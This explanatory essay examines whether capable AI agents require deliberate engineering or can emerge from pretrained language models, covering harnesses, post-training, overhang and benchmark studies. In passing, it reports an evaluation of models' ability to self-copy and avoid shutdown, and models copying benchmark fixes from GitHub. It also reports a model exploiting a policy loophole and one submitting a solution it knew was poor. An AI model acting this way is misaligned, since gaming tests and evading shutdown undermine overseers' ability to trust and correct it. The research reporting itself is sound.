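# Does building capable AI agents take hard, deliberate engineering, or can agents emerge from existing systems?

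## What the dispute is about and how an AI agent is put together

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and adjusting to their results. Most agents in use today combine a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) with ordinary software that lets the model read files, run programs or operate a browser. AI forecasters mostly agree on that description but disagree about where agents' abilities come from. Some expect capable agents only after years of deliberate, piecemeal engineering. Others think existing models already have most of the ability, so a capable agent could emerge quickly and cheaply from a model built for another purpose.

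A short exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, illustrates the disagreement. David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* (2023) against building systems whose work people cannot judge for themselves, such as an AI chief executive. He added in the comments that how developers train a model matters a great deal. He had in mind reinforcement learning (RL), in which a training program scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Without RL or another method aimed at producing agents, he wrote, "you probably don't get agents for a long time (if ever)".

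A commenter, Ediz Ucar, doubted this and offered a recipe. It starts with a hypothetical perfect oracle, a system that only answers questions. Someone connects it to tools that can affect the real world, asks it which action with those tools would best serve a given goal, carries out the answer, feeds the outcome back, and repeats. The result behaves like an agent, though no step involves training.

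Krueger replied that he had meant "other training schemes" to include this, since a person who wires a language model into a loop is deliberately engineering an agent. Ucar answered that the label hardly matters if we care about how soon agents arrive, because someone will build them even if you don't. Krueger didn't disagree, and said that in that case you go without agents for a long time while someone else gets them.

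By the end, the two sides disagree less than they first seemed to. Both accept that somebody has to write the loop, but they still disagree about how much work that takes. Ucar's recipe makes it a tiny job, largely because it assumes a perfect oracle. An oracle that can always name the best next action has already solved the planning, so the loop only has to carry out those actions. The exchange doesn't address whether real language models come close enough to that oracle, which is an empirical question.

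Whether the engineering is hard is also a separate question from whether it is deliberate. Writing Ucar's loop is deliberate but easy. Training a large language model is hard, but the people who first did it were mostly not trying to make agents.

### What counts as an agent, and as a capable one

People have used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defined it as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A few weeks later, Willison noted a vaguer definition in OpenAI's press material, a system that can do work independently for the user. That definition would cover much ordinary office automation.

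Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, mention a criterion from RL research that is more useful for deciding which systems count as agents. An agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A script that copies files every night fails this test because it would keep running even if its copy command were replaced with one that deletes files. A coding agent passes when the usual command for running tests returns an error and it tries another one.

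Behaviour of that second kind is called goal-directed. The agent keeps working towards an outcome and changes its approach when something blocks it. The term describes only the behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles a wish. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, since an agent may recover from one obstacle and give up at the next.

By Willison's definition, a loop around a very weak model is already an agent, so the dispute is about capable agents. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla, gave a usable test in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern you would hire, and asking when you would give the agent the work instead. He said you couldn't yet, because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't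 use a computer properly, and didn't remember what you told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years, hence his phrase "the decade of agents".

Karpathy revised part of that verdict within a few months. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted that February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The news site The Decoder, in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, called his change of mind a dramatic reversal. That seems a little strong, because the February remark concerns coding and came with "a number of asterisks", whereas the intern test covers a whole job, including remembering what the boss said a month ago. It's still a large update from a sceptic, and anyone who cites the October interview should cite the later remark as well.

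### One bug, followed through the parts

A present-day agent has three main ingredients: pretraining, post-training and a harness. A small task from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, shows what each contributes. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, without labels or a particular task in mind. The result is a base model. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy said that pretraining does two unrelated things. The network picks up knowledge, and it also learns general procedures, such as finding a pattern in the text it is given and continuing it.

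This already helps a lot with the login bug, because a text collection of that size contains many login functions, complaints about broken ones and corrections. Given the faulty function followed by a line announcing the corrected version, a good base model may well write the missing check. But if it sees only the complaint, it may just as well continue with a second complaint, because complaints often follow one another in such documents and pretraining does not distinguish requests from other text.

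Karpathy tried something close to skipping this stage and training an agent to act from the start. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. He now thinks the work came far too early. A network that begins by pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce and the computing is wasted. Developers of today's computer-using agents start from a language model instead.

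Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Plaat and colleagues describe a typical sequence. Developers fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good answers, tune it further to follow instructions, and then align it with what users want, often through RL on human ratings or on results that a program can verify. After the first two stages, which train the model by imitation, it responds to requests. If a user asks it to fix the login bug, it prints a corrected function. The user must then paste in the function and run it, and return to the model if it fails.

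RL can improve the model further. Developers give it a task in an environment, which is a simulated workplace such as a copy of a code repository. A grader scores the attempt, for example by running the repository's tests. Over many attempts, the model becomes more likely to do things that lead to passing tests, such as opening a file before editing it and reading the error message afterwards.

The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent: the loop, the tools, the memory and the prompts. Some sources call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes confusion about both words even among practitioners. A language model only outputs text, so every action on the outside world passes through this layer. With the login bug, a run might go like this:

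1. The harness sends the model the bug report and a description of three tools, which read a file, edit a file and run the tests.
2. The model outputs a line that names the reading tool and the login file. The harness recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the text so far.
3. The harness sends the whole longer text back to the model, which outputs an edit that rejects empty passwords. The harness applies the edit.
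4. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The test that submits an empty password passes. Another test, which submits no password value at all, fails, and the harness adds the error to the text.
5. The model outputs a second edit and another request for the tests. Both pass, the model outputs a closing message without a tool request, and the harness stops.

Step 4 makes this an agent, because the failed test changed what came next. In a simple harness like this, the model keeps no record of its own between steps. The model can use information from step 2 later only because the harness sends the text again.

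According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A poor score may mean that the model can't do the job or that the harness truncated an error message.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "agents could emerge from existing models" runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

- *Skill comes free.* A network that learns to predict text thereby learns how to act, including how to take a bug apart and what to try when the first fix fails.
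- *Assembly is cheap.* Whatever the model still lacks, a modest amount of software around it will supply.
- *Goals arise unasked.* A system comes to pursue ends that nobody gave it.

Karpathy accepts that some skill can emerge without being deliberately engineered. He thinks pretraining has to supply the representations before anything else can work, but he also said the problems left to solve in 2025 were difficult and would take a decade.

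Ucar's recipe is the clearest statement of the view that agents are easy to assemble, and people who test models have built them in a similar way. Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, described how her team checked whether a language model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They wrote a small amount of code that let the model execute programs, which made it "something that's more like an agent". This is good evidence that giving a model the form of an agent takes little work, but it doesn't show how well the agent performed, which is what the dispute is about.

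A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* takes the other side, expecting developers to rely on end-to-end RL in complicated environments. The agent-like computation would then be inside the network, with much less of it in readable steps connected by a harness. Krueger's original remark is closer to this view, though he widened it in a follow-up to include harnesses.

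In Ucar's recipe, a person supplies the agent's goal. His last point, that someone will make agents regardless, is about human incentives, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued at length that such incentives turn tools into agents. Neither argument depends on a model developing goals of its own.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* takes the cautious position on that question. It tentatively concludes that RL ties abilities from pretraining together into goal pursuit, but does not treat the evidence as conclusive. It also objects to the RL field's use of "agent" for whatever RL produces, because the word makes this conclusion feel settled before anyone has checked. A more worried participant in Krueger's thread thought that, in a large enough model, even a tiny quirk of behaviour could lead to disaster without anyone training the model to act.

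Some cases fall between assigned goals and goals that arise unasked. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a benchmark problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the booking policy. The attempt failed the evaluation as written, although the result was better for the user. I would not count this as an unasked goal, because the goal came from the task and only the method was a surprise, but an observer could mistake it for one.

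A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might believe that models absorb most of the skill from text and still think that agents will fail at long jobs without years of RL. Someone else might think assembling agents is easy and expect them to pursue only the goals people give them. A person could also consistently believe that capable agents take hard, deliberate training and that this training gives them goals nobody intended, in which case the engineers and the people who worry about emergence would both be right.

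### Why forecasts turn on the answer

A common measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes. If a good programmer would need twenty minutes to fix the login bug, and a model succeeds on about half of tasks of that length, the model's 50% time horizon is roughly twenty minutes.

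If capable agents need deliberate work in every area, then each new kind of job requires its own environments and graders and a long list of repairs, all of which take money and staff. Progress would be gradual, and people could see it in products and in a time horizon that they can plot and extrapolate.

If turning models into agents takes little work, the plot can mislead because of overhang, which is ability that existing models already have and that a small further step would release at once. If companies spend billions on larger language models and only millions on turning them into agents, a small team with a better harness could improve the performance of many existing models within weeks. A forecaster who had extended the old curve would not have predicted that jump. The old curve would also have understated what the models could do, because evaluators had measured them with weak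 harnesses.

Krueger's advice therefore has a drawback. If developers keep making models larger but don't train them to act, unused ability builds up. The worried participant in his thread objected that this would be an unstable situation in which anyone who fine-tunes a model could cause a catastrophe. By the same logic, early spending on agents might make later progress smoother, because it uses up the easy gains while the models are still weak. Krueger replied that limiting the size of models and not training them to act need not conflict, since a world concerned and coordinated enough to manage one would probably manage the other.

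A sudden improvement doesn't prove that there was an overhang. Karpathy said that programming changed in December 2025 and "not gradually", but he credited better models, with more coherence over long tasks and more tenacity. The result of months of post-training could feel like a sudden change if models have to cross some threshold to be useful. A cleaner test for overhang is to keep the model fixed and change only the harness. If last year's model can then do much longer tasks, it already had the ability.

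## What pretraining supplies without anyone designing it

In December 2016, about eighteen months before its first GPT model, OpenAI tried to build general computer-using agents by starting with acting and leaving language for later. *Universe* (2016) introduced the platform behind Karpathy's web agent, on which a program worked from the pixels of a screen, as a person does. The release had about a thousand environments, mostly simple browser games, and also 80 small web tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email client. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) described the web platform in *World of Bits* and identified collecting a large, varied set of tasks and giving each one a well-defined reward as the two main challenges.

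The usual training method was to start an agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials, repeating whatever earned reward. This works when reward comes often. After an hour of training, OpenAI's starter agent scored +17 at a speeded-up version of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and human players got −11. Some of the browser tasks were much harder because they posed "difficult exploration problems" for RL, and OpenAI solved them by training the network to copy recordings of humans instead.

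If replying to an email takes ten actions in the right order, and a random agent has a one in twenty chance of getting each one right, it would finish the task about once in ten trillion attempts. Tens of millions of trials would almost certainly produce no reward. Karpathy thinks this is why the language model had to come first, and he told Patel that the Atari-playing agents of the same period were also premature.

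Pretraining removed a large part of the engineering work. A model that already connects "reply to Anna" with a Reply button, a text box and a Send button will sometimes complete the task on its first tries. Pretraining also replaced much of the work of gathering demonstrations. In 2016 OpenAI was compiling a dataset of human play and asking volunteers to contribute. The web already contained a far larger written record of people doing things.

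### How predicting text can teach planning and recovery

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. During pretraining, a program computes a penalty at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

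Suppose a forum post includes a terminal session in which someone tries to install a program, gets an error about missing permissions and types another command. A network that has only learned which commands are common might give that command a probability of 1 in 20, for a penalty of about 4.3 bits. A network that connects the error with its usual remedy might give it 1 in 2, for a penalty of 1 bit. Because training reduces this penalty, it pushes the network towards making the connection.

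The same pressure applies across billions of documents. A recipe's later steps depend on the dish and on what is already in the pan. Software manuals pair commands with their results, and help threads often record a first fix that failed and a second that worked. Nobody had to label these examples as planning, tool use or recovery.

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining produces this ability because many documents, such as glossaries and interview transcripts, set up a pattern and then keep to it. A network that extracts the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better, so training favours networks that can learn while reading. Karpathy thought the network's layers might run something like a small training procedure as they do this, though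 he added that nobody really knows.

In-context learning lets an agent pick up a format for using tools from one worked example. It also lets the agent change its next step in response to an error message, as happened when the test failed with the login bug.

Two essays disagree about how far prediction can take a network. *Process vs. Product*, from the time of GPT-4, argues that training data mostly contains finished work: "We don't show them writing and editing, we just show them books." If so, pretraining should be weakest at teaching the exploration and revision that long tasks need. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the primes from the product has to factor.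 The abilities of human writers therefore set no obvious limit on the network's.

The objection about finished work is easier to test because it predicts a particular weakness. Help threads and terminal logs record corrections, but they are probably a small part of the pretraining data.

### Language models as models of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a more precise account of what a network might learn about writers. He borrowed a standard model of action from philosophy, in which a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I that fits them, and produces an utterance U:

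(B, D) ~ p_agent(·, ·), then I ~ p_intention(· | B, D), then U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

A language model sees only utterances during training. Andreas claims that predicting them well sometimes leads the network to represent parts of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them, and that these representations then affect the text it generates.

Andreas first tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 ten-statement documents with no author labels and trained a small network on them. The documents the network then generated split almost evenly among the three types. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial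 state to the average for A-type authors, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia had no coherent point of view, but the network learned to keep to one author's view within a document. Andreas reviewed similar findings in larger models. In one study, researchers edited a network's representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty, and the network then never generated an instruction to pour it out. In another, a language model answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. It answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt described a careful professor, and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

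This is evidence that text prediction teaches models something about goals and beliefs, though only in narrow cases, as Andreas emphasised, and he did not think it amounted to an agent. The models of 2022 could not form long-term memories, planned poorly, and could not handle continuous perception and control. He expected that overcoming some of these limitations would need new kinds of model, but thought that pretraining would make the later interactive training much more efficient.

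*Simulators*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes more sharply between a model and the characters in its text. It compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person pursuing a goal and a falling rock but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a model can generate a scheming smuggler or a weather report, depending on the prompt. The essay concludes that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents pursuing any goal, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's power, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

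If this is right, a base model can have an agent's skills without anything to keep it working on the user's task. A character in a story may give up, or the scene may end, and a good predictor has to allow for both. So we should expect base models to act competently for stretches but be bad at finishing tasks.

### Early experiments on plans

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested whether models could already produce usable plans for household tasks, such as making breakfast, without further training. They used 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated house with 42 basic actions. Each model saw one example task with its plan, then the name of a new task. Ten human annotators judged whether each plan would accomplish the task, and the simulator separately checked whether it could run the plan.

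The annotators accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 70% of human-written plans. The humans had to use a restrictive interface, which probably lowered their score. The simulator could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. Some used words it didn't recognise, such as "open TV" where it needed "switch on TV". Others broke its common-sense rules, such as by taking milk from a closed fridge.

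Huang and colleagues then added a second language model that replaced each proposed step with the closest of 47,522 permitted ones. They put the permitted step back into the text before generating the next, and picked an example similar to the task. With these changes, the simulator could run 73% of GPT-3's plans. For Codex, a smaller model for code, the share rose from 18% to 79%. The weights of both models were unchanged, so the main obstacle to execution had been a format mismatch.

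However, the share of GPT-3 plans that annotators judged correct fell to 66%, partly because the simulator lacked some necessary actions. Executability alone could also be misleading. The simulator could run 39% of the plans from a version of the much weaker GPT-2, but mostly because the model had copied the example instead of planning the new task.

These models also wrote their plans without feedback from the house, so the experiment tested whether they knew what to do, not whether they could do it.

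### What base models can and can't do on real tasks

Testing the second ability took longer. As late as October 2025, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, considered it infeasible to run base models on full agent tasks because the models struggled with complex instructions and multi-step work. They instead turned successful agent runs into multiple-choice and fill-in questions. They also found that ordinary tests of base models predicted later agent performance poorly. Six models with nearly equal scores on a general knowledge test differed by 30 points on a software benchmark after post-training.

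A year later, a team with several of the same members did run base models on full tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented each task as a document for the model to continue, with actions and results marked off in a simple format. They supplied the first three steps from another model's run, after checking that these didn't give away the answer. If a model tried to submit before editing anything, or kept repeating an action, it got one short hint, but the software never wrote an edit for it.

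The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects. The best base model, MiMo-V2.5-Base, fixed 37.7% of the bugs in a single attempt, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 34.2%. Two of the weaker models fixed about 7%. Results also depended heavily on the format in which a model had to write its actions. On a sample of 100 tasks, the Qwen model solved 4% using JSON, a strict data format, and 33% using the format the researchers settled on.

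Qin and colleagues also compared the two strongest base models with their post-trained versions:

| Share of attempts or cases, in % | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
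| Left no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

This roughly matches what *Process vs. Product* would predict. The base models usually ran tests but often failed to act on the results, and they seldom ended a run by declaring the work done. The Qwen model edited and tested readily but was bad at recovering and finishing, while the MiMo model often kept exploring without making a useful edit.

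The comparison can't show exactly how much post-training contributed, because the post-trained models ran in the standard harness, without the three opening steps or the hints. Qin and colleagues call it descriptive for that reason. Still, the large differences in revising and submitting are in the same direction in both model families.

MiMo-V2.5-Base could fix many of the 500 bugs, but not reliably. Over eight attempts at each bug, it fixed 59% at least once and only 16% every time.

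### Recent base models contain deliberate agent data

Some of this comes from data that developers added to train agents. They now put records of agents at work, usually called trajectories, into the later stages of pretraining, so a "base model" may already have been trained to act.

Qin and colleagues tracked this change in their own model. At the end of the second training stage, before it had trained on any trajectories, the model solved 10% of the SWE-bench tasks. It already produced valid tool calls 97% of the time, but only 36% of its runs ended in a usable code change. In the third stage they added trajectories, and the score rose to 27%. They also extended the length of the training text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to the trajectories alone. Two further stages raised the score to only 31%.

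*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar gap. A version of the model trained on difficult reasoning problems but without tool-use data did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks after both received the same brief agent training, so reasoning ability didn't turn into agent ability by itself. Adding tool-use data during pretraining narrowed the gap substantially, and later RL was more stable and reached higher performance.

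The undesigned part of pretraining seems to supply a lot of knowledge and enough familiarity with formats to operate tools, but a much smaller share of the persistence. The 10% figure comes from a single mid-sized model, and even its second stage included instruction-following examples. A larger model trained only on ordinary text might do considerably better.

### Is the rest a thin addition?

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a language model to a forklift, which lifts far more than its driver could but has no destination of its own. The driver may be a person or an AI agent built from the model by fine-tuning, RL or prompting. In the comments on the essay, he estimated that the pretrained predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing in such an agent, with a "light 'adapter'" on top.

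Barak's reason is that training on fixed text allows trillions of small corrections, far more than a system can make if it has to act and wait for a reward. If intelligence grows with the computing spent on it, then most of it comes from static prediction. A commenter agreed that a predictor is easily turned into an agent, citing AutoGPT, an early program that ran a GPT model in a loop. But the commenter suspected that Barak's claim was "either less interesting or less true" than Barak thought.

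Some later evidence supports Barak. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents had ten hours on a single graphics processor to post-train small base models. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained release. Official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours. The result is narrow, though, because the ten-hour model was trained for one test, while Google's also has to chat, reason and behave safely. Models also learn this part of agency early, as shown by Qin and colleagues' own model, which made valid tool calls 97% of the time.

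The gaps in the table are harder to explain if post-training is only a light adapter. MiMo's success rate nearly doubled after post-training, and its rate of submitting a solution more than tripled. If the base model holds most of the intelligence, much of it can't be used until the model is trained to finish its work.

Agent training's share of computing is also a poor measure of its share of human effort. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training set of about 39 billion tokens, with over a million trajectories. Patel put the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, so the agent data is about a quarter of one percent as large, close to Barak's proportions. But building it meant collecting runs from more than ten harnesses, because experience in one transfers poorly to others, and filtering out leaked solutions, unfinished runs and repetitive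 loops. Barak is probably right that the addition takes little computing, but it takes a lot of deliberate work.

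## How a harness turns a model into an agent, and how much it adds

Agent training takes a lot of deliberate work, but a harness can be very short, because its core is a loop that fits in nine lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
for step in 1 to max_steps:
    output = model(history)
    append output to history
    if output contains no tool request:
        return output
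    result = run the requested tool
    append result to history
return "stopped: out of steps"
```

Only the third line calls a neural network. In the login repair from the first section, this loop repeated until the model wrote a message without a tool request. Evaluators often call a bare loop like this ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

Some working agents are short programs. mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness for programming tasks, gives the model only one tool, a command line, and its developers advertise it as a 100-line agent. Commercial harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex contain far more code.

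### What the rest of a harness does

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide a harness's work into six jobs: choosing what the model observes, managing its context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results. The most debated additions are memory, tools, planning prompts and sub-agents.

Memory is a problem because the history grows at every step, and a bare loop fails once the history exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), this ended 11 of 45 runs when a mid-sized Qwen model worked on hard bug reports in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and the open-source harness OpenCode lost at most one run this way because they compact the history, replacing the older part with something shorter. Most of the 11 overflows were on tasks that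 the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so compaction prevented more overflows than failures.

A long history is also expensive because the harness resends all of it at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends about 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10 million tokens, though the final history is only 200,000 tokens long. The harness also resends the opening instructions and tool descriptions each time, which take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code. Model providers charge much less for text they have just processed, which reduces the cost a lot.

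A command line is enough to read, edit and test code, but Claude Code and OpenCode also include separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of tools seems to matter little for a strong model. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code once without the file-editing tools and once without the command line. Both times, it stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks.

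Planning prompts are instructions to write a to-do list or a full plan before acting. They can help a model that would otherwise act too hastily, but a model can also get stuck following its plan. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, discovered only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

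Sub-agents are additional copies of the loop, each with its own history. Claude Code's main loop can start one to search a large codebase. If the sub-agent returns only its answer, the files it opened don't fill up the main history. METR's harness Triframe uses sub-agents before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness then executes the highest-rated proposal.

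### Could a better loop release a capable agent overnight?

Because the loop is so short, some people worry that the hard part is already done and that there is a large overhang. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could have built transformative AI but nobody had realised it was possible.

The overhang argument for agents is that language models already plan, forecast and write programs well when asked, but do little with these abilities on their own because no software calls them repeatedly and carries out what they propose. Whoever writes the right loop would get an agent with all of these abilities from the start. In older accounts of AI development, agents start out weak and people get years of practice with incompetent ones. If there is a large overhang of unused ability, that practice period may never happen.

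The argument works only if the ability is limited by software. If the model needs more training, a weekend of clever programming won't unlock the ability, although months of RL might.

The first popular test was AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked the user for a role and a few goals, then called GPT-4 in a loop. At each step the model had to output its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as a web search, a file edit or a request to start another GPT agent. The program also kept a searchable store of earlier results. AutoGPT therefore had tools, memory, planning prompts and sub-agents, which is most of what a 2026 harness has. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

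It didn't work very well. Users complained of agents that repeated the same search, lost track of what they had finished, or kept splitting a small goal into more subgoals while the bill for model calls went up. If any sensible loop could have turned GPT-4 into a capable agent, the many people experimenting with loops that year should have found one that did. This is decent evidence against the strong form of the argument, but it's anecdotal, and it leaves open whether a much better harness would have helped.

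The models that followed probably had some overhang. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified when evaluators put little effort into drawing out its abilities and 62.2% when they put in a lot. A harness that nearly doubles the score is useful, but fixing bugs from short reports is still some way from taking over a job.

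### Two careful comparisons that disagree

METR publishes time horizons for AI models, and sceptics often say its plain harnesses must understate what models can do in products like Claude Code. METR tested this in February 2026. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. It drew many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of samples, about what you'd expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked a little better for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

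The researcher who ran the tests also checked whether they had been unfair to the commercial harnesses. They read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces. They also quadrupled Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed its time horizon. They couldn't correct for the fact that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

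Results on CORE-Bench, by contrast, suggest that the harness can make a large difference. The benchmark asks an agent to reproduce results from a published scientific paper, given its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their standard harness, CORE-Agent. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that it did far better in Claude Code, they tested it there and got 78%.

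Fixing errors in the grading raised the Claude Code score to 95%. That score isn't comparable with the 42%, which came from the old grading. Under the old grading, the gain was 36 points, which is still large.

Other models didn't gain as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, while Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The developers weren't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and got in the way of stronger ones. If either explanation is right, the 42% is better evidence of how badly a harness can fit a model than of how much a clever harness can add.

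### The case that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend the strongest claim on this side. They write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in harness H, and split its variance into parts:

Var B(M, H) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The model term is how much models differ after averaging over harnesses, the harness term is how much harnesses differ after averaging over models, and the interaction term is whatever depends on the particular pairing. Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness and interaction terms together are larger than the model term when frontier models of comparable strength are compared on long tasks.

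They reason that a model only receives the text the harness gives it, so if the harness truncates an error message or drops the original instructions from the history, a better model cannot recover them. Their main data come from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug reports and feature requests, six leading models in the same standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The top one, Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, a team kept the model fixed and raised the score from 52.8% to 66.5% by improving the prompts, the checking and other parts of the harness.

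These are large effects, but most such comparisons use one run per setup. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified scored up to 6 points apart. They then used rerunning the same setup as their baseline for comparison.

### Swapping the harness against simply running it again

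Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran each model in at least one of these harnesses with nothing changed. They split SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person over an hour and 447 easier ones. They cut the agents off from the internet because, in early trials with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub 71% of the time. A harness with a good browsing tool could therefore have scored higher by making it easier to copy the answer.

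On the hard tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The same model edited much the same files under different harnesses, about as consistently as it did across reruns of the same setup.

On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. These two harnesses send the most and the least text at every step, so the result is evidence against the view that elaborate harnesses make agents more capable.

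Reruns also show how easily a harness effect can appear by chance. With one DeepSeek model, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant gap for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro and got a similar result on 642 of them. They ran three open-weight models in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest model.

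They also found that the model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction between them for 0.4%. Nearly all the rest came from the task and from run-to-run variation. The model's share is about four times the other two combined, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues claim. This is evidence against their claim but doesn't cleanly refute it, because Inkling is weaker than the other two models and the tasks were easy for all of them, which leaves a harness little room to help.

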